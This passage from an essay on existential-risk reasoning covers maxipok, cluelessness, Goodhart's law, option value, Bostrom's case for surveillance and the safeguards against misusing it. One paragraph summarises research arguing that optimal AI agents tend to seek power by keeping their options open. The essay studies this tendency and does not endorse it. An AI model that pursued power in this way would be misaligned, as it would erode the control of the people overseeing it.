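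Even for this person, though, waiting for information may be worth much more than the 200,000 lives they expect to gain by acting now. Suppose they could first get news about whether the future will be good, and the news had a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they went ahead only after good news, the plan would be worth

(0.501 × 0.6 − 0.499 × 0.4) × 10⁸ ≈ 10 million lives,

about 50 times as much. This is a strong argument for research and reflection, if the news can arrive before the danger does. It doesn't help with a pandemic that might happen next year.

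Others think that weak evidence should leave us with a range of probabilities. If every value of q from 40 to 60 per cent is reasonable, the same cut in risk is worth anything from −20 million to +20 million lives. Greaves compares three rules for such cases:

- Under the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. The person may support the cut or not.
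- Under the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range. Neither choice is permissible.
- Under the third rule, which she finds the most promising description of cluelessness, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible.

None of these rules implies that the person should support the cut. Maxipok gives guidance only where every probability in the range favours the same act. An act could pass that test if we are sure enough that it will shift probability from a bad lock-in to a good one. Otherwise, the act could again be beneficial under some probabilities in the range and harmful under others.

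A third approach is to set aside effects we can't assess and act on the rest. Someone can then give bed nets to prevent malaria without deciding whether a larger population is good for the next million years. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman with the same title as his paper, gives this approach some support by arguing that huge invisible stakes don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. People who take this approach can still work to prevent pandemics for the sake of those alive now. But they can't justify that work by the lives of later generations or the choices it leaves open to them, because those are among the effects they have set aside.

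The result can depend on how we group the effects. Suppose an act benefits people today by 10. In the far future it changes the welfare of one group by x − 20 and that of another by −x, where x could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. If we consider the two future changes separately, we can't tell whether either is good or bad, so we set both aside and the act seems to be worth 10. But the two changes always add up to −20, so if we consider them together, the act does more harm than good.

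Center on Long-Term Risk's essay describes a less tidy version of this problem, using safer seat belts as an example. They save lives, but the survivors go on to eat meat, which harms farm animals. Safer cars also encourage people to drive more and build more car parks, which reduces the number of wild animals that suffer. More driving adds to climate change, which could make politics less stable. The verdict on seat belts can change with each additional effect we count before setting aside the rest.

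## How can these criteria be gamed?

The verdict on seat belts depends on which effects people count, and someone who already wants a particular answer can count accordingly. A criterion can also fail when everybody is honest. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it in order to control something. This is the original form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguished four ways it can happen:

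- Selection on noise: a high score partly reflects error, so whoever picks the highest score also picks some of the error.
- Extreme values: people learn how a proxy relates to the goal in ordinary conditions, then push it into a range where the relation is different. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for.
- Mistaken causation: someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as a teacher does by altering pupils' marks.
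- Deliberate manipulation: someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Deliberate manipulation requires someone with other aims, but people can make the other three mistakes while sincerely trying to protect the future, just as the doctors who prescribed the drugs tested in CAST were trying to save their patients.

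### Choosing the project with the best estimate

A donor following Maxipok should support whatever most reduces existential risk, but can only estimate each project's effect. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the donor compares 100 projects of equal cost. Their true reductions in risk average 10 parts in a billion, with a standard deviation of 3. The errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 4, so the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 (3² + 4² = 5²).

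The highest of 100 such estimates will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 22.5. The expected true benefit of that project is

10 + 9/(9 + 16) × (22.5 − 10) = 14.5.

The winning estimate is more than 50% higher than the true benefit, although none of the 100 estimates was biased. If the donor compares 10,000 projects, the highest estimate will be about 29, and the expected true benefit of that project will be about 17. Comparing more projects leads the donor to a better one, but also to a larger overestimate of its benefit.

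Picking the highest estimate is still the right choice here because all the estimates are equally noisy, but it can be the wrong choice when some projects are harder to assess than others. Suppose a well-studied project has an estimate of 15 and a typical error of 1, while a speculative one has an estimate of 25 and a typical error of 9. The same formula gives expected benefits of 14.5 for the well-studied project and 11.5 for the speculative one, so a donor who picked the higher estimate would choose the worse project.

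*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes selection on noise as probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct for. The correction uses Bayes's theorem, as this calculation does. But the donor has to know how large the errors usually are, and there is no record of prevented existential catastrophes to check past estimates against.

The damage also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only limited damage. But if very large errors are much more common than very large benefits, the highest-scoring options can get worse as their scores rise. For example, suppose one estimate in 100 contains a slip that adds 1,000 to it. Among 500 projects, there is a 99 per cent chance that the highest estimate contains such a slip, and choosing that project is little better than choosing at random.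 Large slips happen in this field, and Bostrom's figure for a tiny cut in risk contained one, although it made the figure too low.

### Moving the line around "OK"

Maxipok can also be gamed, because reasonable people disagree about how good a future has to be to count as OK. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a flourishing future, a 50 per cent chance of a stable but poor one and a 30 per cent chance of extinction. An agency responsible for raising the probability of an OK outcome could raise its reported figure from 20 to 70 per cent by counting the stable but poor future as OK. It could then report a further improvement from a policy that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point but shifted half of the chance of a flourishing future to the stable but poor one.

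Raising the standard for an acceptable future can be just as useful to a fanatic. If every future except one group's utopia counts as a catastrophe, that group can describe defeating its opponents as preventing an existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the leading definitions already favour one group's values. Under Bostrom's classification, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp call the outlook behind this classification "techno-utopian" and think few people share it.

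One suggestion is to study the causes and probability of extinction separately from the question of which societies are worth having. This would leave less room to change what counts as a catastrophe, because people can agree on whether anyone is still alive. But a measure based only on extinction would miss permanent tyranny, which Greaves had good reason to include.

People can also relabel a cause they already favour. Because maxipok puts existential risk first, advocates have a strong incentive to present their cause as a way to reduce it. Nearly every cause can be linked to existential risk somehow. Better schools might produce wiser voters, who might choose more peaceful governments, which might be less likely to start a war that ends humanity. If a school programme cut existential risk by one part in a trillion, it would save 10,000 lives in expectation on Bostrom's Earth-only estimate.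 An advocate could claim this effect, and no observation could show that the true figure is 100 lives. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this kind of behaviour with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

Advocates can also choose among published estimates of total risk. Cremer and Kemp cite figures for the coming century of one in six, more than one in four, and one in two. One group in the forecasting tournament gave 1 per cent. Depending on the estimate used, a programme that removes a hundredth of the total risk would cut it by anything from 0.01 to 0.5 percentage points. The highest figure covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, while the lowest covers only extinction, which makes it easier to pick a convenient number without saying anything false.

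Cremer and Kemp report that journalists have already repeatedly described Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers other existential catastrophes. So far, only reasoning about people's incentives supports the expectation that they will lower the bar for "OK" or relabel their causes.

### Options on paper, and options for whom

Someone who wants to block a decision can use option value to postpone it forever. In the earlier example of an irreversible act, acting at once was worth 20 and waiting for reliable news was worth 55, before subtracting any losses from delay. If each year's delay loses 5, waiting until next year is worth 50. If the news doesn't arrive, the first year's loss can't be recovered, so the comparison is again 50 against 20. An opponent can therefore win the argument for delay every year by promising news the next. After seven years the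 losses total 35, which equals the original value of perfect information (the difference between 55 and 20).

People can detect an empty promise if it comes with a date. Suppose they think a research programme is equally likely to be genuine or a pretext, and that a genuine one has a 90 per cent chance of producing news each year while a pretext never produces any. After one year without news, the chance that the programme is genuine falls to 9 per cent, and after three years to 0.1 per cent. A promise that humanity will "eventually" be wise enough to decide can't be tested this way, because no length of time without results is evidence against it.

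A government can also offer options that nobody is able to use. Consider again the empty planet, which was worth 9 if our descendants could choose later between wilderness and cities, and 6.5 if we committed it to wilderness now. Suppose the law permits cities, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that people who want them will be able to build them. Leaving the choice open is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3) = 6.75.

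The legal right adds 0.25, whereas a usable one would add 2.5. Treating the two as equal confuses correlation with causation. Free societies tend to have many legal options, but writing more options into law doesn't give people the money, information or safety they need to use them. The Soviet constitution, for example, gave each republic the right to leave, but for decades none could safely try. The republics did leave as the central government weakened, so a right on paper may still be worth keeping.

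Even when options are real, keeping one's own options open can amount to gaining power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) proves a version of this for idealised AI agents. Suppose going left leads to one final state, while going right lets the agent choose between two. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and four of them put the highest reward on the right. More generally, suppose the options on the right include a copy of those on the left and some others. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of arranging them among the states favour going right as favour going left. Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve different goals, so going right also tends to increase the agent's power. The theorem applies to perfect decision-makers in finite worlds with suitable symmetries, and doesn't show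 when such agents would take power from others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that finding power useful is different from pursuing it at any cost. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the idea that they would, but shows that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

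A country that builds the only fleet able to reach other stars could truthfully say it was keeping its options open, whatever it planned to do with them. To judge whether humanity has gained options, we also have to count the options other countries have lost.

### Safety as a reason for surveillance

Existential security invites a different abuse, because frightened people may accept a great deal of control. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019, made a careful case that safety might require it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

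- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of coordination.
- People have widely varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

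Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't eliminate those materials, and threats of punishment wouldn't stop people who were willing to die. Reducing the number of such people would help surprisingly little. If a weapon is equally likely to need one attacker, ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on, halving the number of willing attackers makes a difference only in the few cases where the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. Bostrom puts the reduction in risk at 5 or 10 per cent.

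States would therefore have to catch attackers while they were still preparing. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers can send police or a drone. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Some dangers, such as pandemics, would also require strong global governance, because they could start in the one country that refused to take part. He adds that such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond.

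Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers no overall judgement on surveillance or global governance, and says he mostly left out the arguments against them because people already know them well. His argument supports the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, not social control in general. He also warns that building a system with this power and leaving it on standby would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to turn the key.

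Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives less support to permanent controls than a government might claim. Civilisation could recover from devastation as he defines it, but might never escape a worldwide tyranny. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but his paper mostly uses the lower threshold of devastation.

Even if the weapon could end civilisation, the result depends on what the hazard rate includes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such an attack over the next century, and a surveillance system would prevent nine tenths of that risk. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance each decade that somebody will use the system to establish a permanent tyranny, which adds up to 9.6 per cent over the century. The system cuts the risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent if only extinction counts, but doubles it to about 10 per cent if permanent tyranny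 also counts. A government could therefore make the system look safe by leaving tyranny out of the calculation. Bostrom replies that a well-designed system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being rushed through in a crisis, which would change the result if the worse system were likely enough.

The same proposal illustrates the problem of extreme values. Treaties and cooperation between states may have made wars less likely, but that record comes from a world with many governments. It is weak evidence about the risks of a single world government, like the one in MacAskill and Assadi's example.

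### Who should decide which risks to take?

Cremer and Kemp object both to such measures and to the way people would choose them. In their view, researchers at a few elite universities, with very rich donors and unusual moral views, have too much influence over decisions that affect everyone. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes total utilitarianism. They want a wider range of people to do the research, and citizens' assemblies and the public to approve or reject the resulting policies.

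They give three main reasons. The people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. A diverse group can solve problems better than a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. Voters who might themselves die in a catastrophe are unlikely to tolerate extreme schemes for the sake of an imagined future.

They also doubt that surveillance is necessary or effective. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and note that those who run it are often among the main creators of dangerous technology. They would rather restrict the technology itself, citing a 1976 treaty against environmental modification as a weapon, which they say seems to have curtailed military research on weather modification. They overstate Bostrom's position when they call the Panopticon his "preferred solution", but he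 does say in his summary for policymakers that general protection against such inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

Governments have used danger to gain power. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them and, according to Cremer and Kemp, broadly underpins the country's present surveillance network. They add that fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons, and to adopt a level of secrecy that did little to stop their spread. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the extra deaths, because weak governments may both use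 more emergency powers and handle disasters badly.

These cases make it reasonable to fear that governments would misuse the goal of existential security in the same way. They don't show that any government has yet done so. Cremer and Kemp say that most people who hold the views they criticise don't intend such misuse.

Democratic approval would protect better against the unusual values of a small group than against a frightened majority. Elected politicians passed the Patriot Act. In Bostrom's story, after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. People who don't yet exist can't vote, although they would live longest under a permanent system.

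### Safeguards and their costs

If a plan has to pass several criteria at once, people can't justify it by its effect on extinction alone. The Panopticon, for example, might do well on extinction but badly on correctability. The rule also filters out some projects that look good by chance. If a worthless project has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each of three criteria, it has only a one in 1,000 chance of passing all of them. However, a good project with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each would fail at least one 27 per cent of the time. Advocates also shouldn't be allowed to choose which criterion to use, because the worthless project has a 27 per cent chance of passing at least one. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several measures leads to similar problems, so the rule can reduce gaming but not end it.

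A threshold set in advance would stop an agency from redefining "OK" after seeing its results, and a deadline would stop endless postponement. Cremer and Kemp suggest a minimum level of plausibility, so that researchers don't work on fictional dangers. But some improbable dangers are real, and advocates will be tempted to push their estimates just above the minimum. A rule that allows emergency measures only after a danger becomes clear could also allow them too late in the cases Bostrom worries about.

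Outside reviewers can correct honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones. In the 100-project example, suppose a second team makes its own estimates, with independent errors of the same size, and the donor averages the two. The winning estimate is now too high by about 5 instead of 8, and the true benefit of the chosen project rises from 14.5 to about 15.5. If the second team copies the first team's assumptions, the donor gains nothing. Review also takes time and can spread dangerous information. In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to make the simple nuclear bomb. He can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining the danger, which would spread the secret. A public assembly would face the same problem with a new pathogen.

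Expiry dates make it harder for emergency powers to become permanent by default. They are less effective once a government has built the equipment, because cameras in every home remain after the law lapses. Bostrom quotes a writer who feared that a system used scrupulously for years would be hard to dismantle and too useful to a later government that wanted to abuse it. A law that expires should therefore also require the government to remove what it built. As with treaties that need renewal, an expiry date may also end a protection people still need.

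Limits on means rule out some acts, such as imprisoning people without trial, regardless of the calculated benefit. They are the most direct answer to anyone who claims that an astronomical future justifies any sacrifice today, and they work even if nobody can find the error in the estimate. However, they would also forbid such an act in the rare case where it really was necessary.

Bostrom's "structured transparency" is a milder limit, under which several independent bodies would have to consent before anyone could use the surveillance system, and officials would see only the information they needed. If five bodies must agree and a would-be tyrant has an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each one, the chance of corrupting all five is one in 100,000. But if each body has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request, at least one will refuse 23 per cent of the time,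 perhaps while somebody is preparing an attack. The protection also depends on the bodies staying independent. If one person can appoint the heads of all five, the chance of abuse could be close to 10 per cent.
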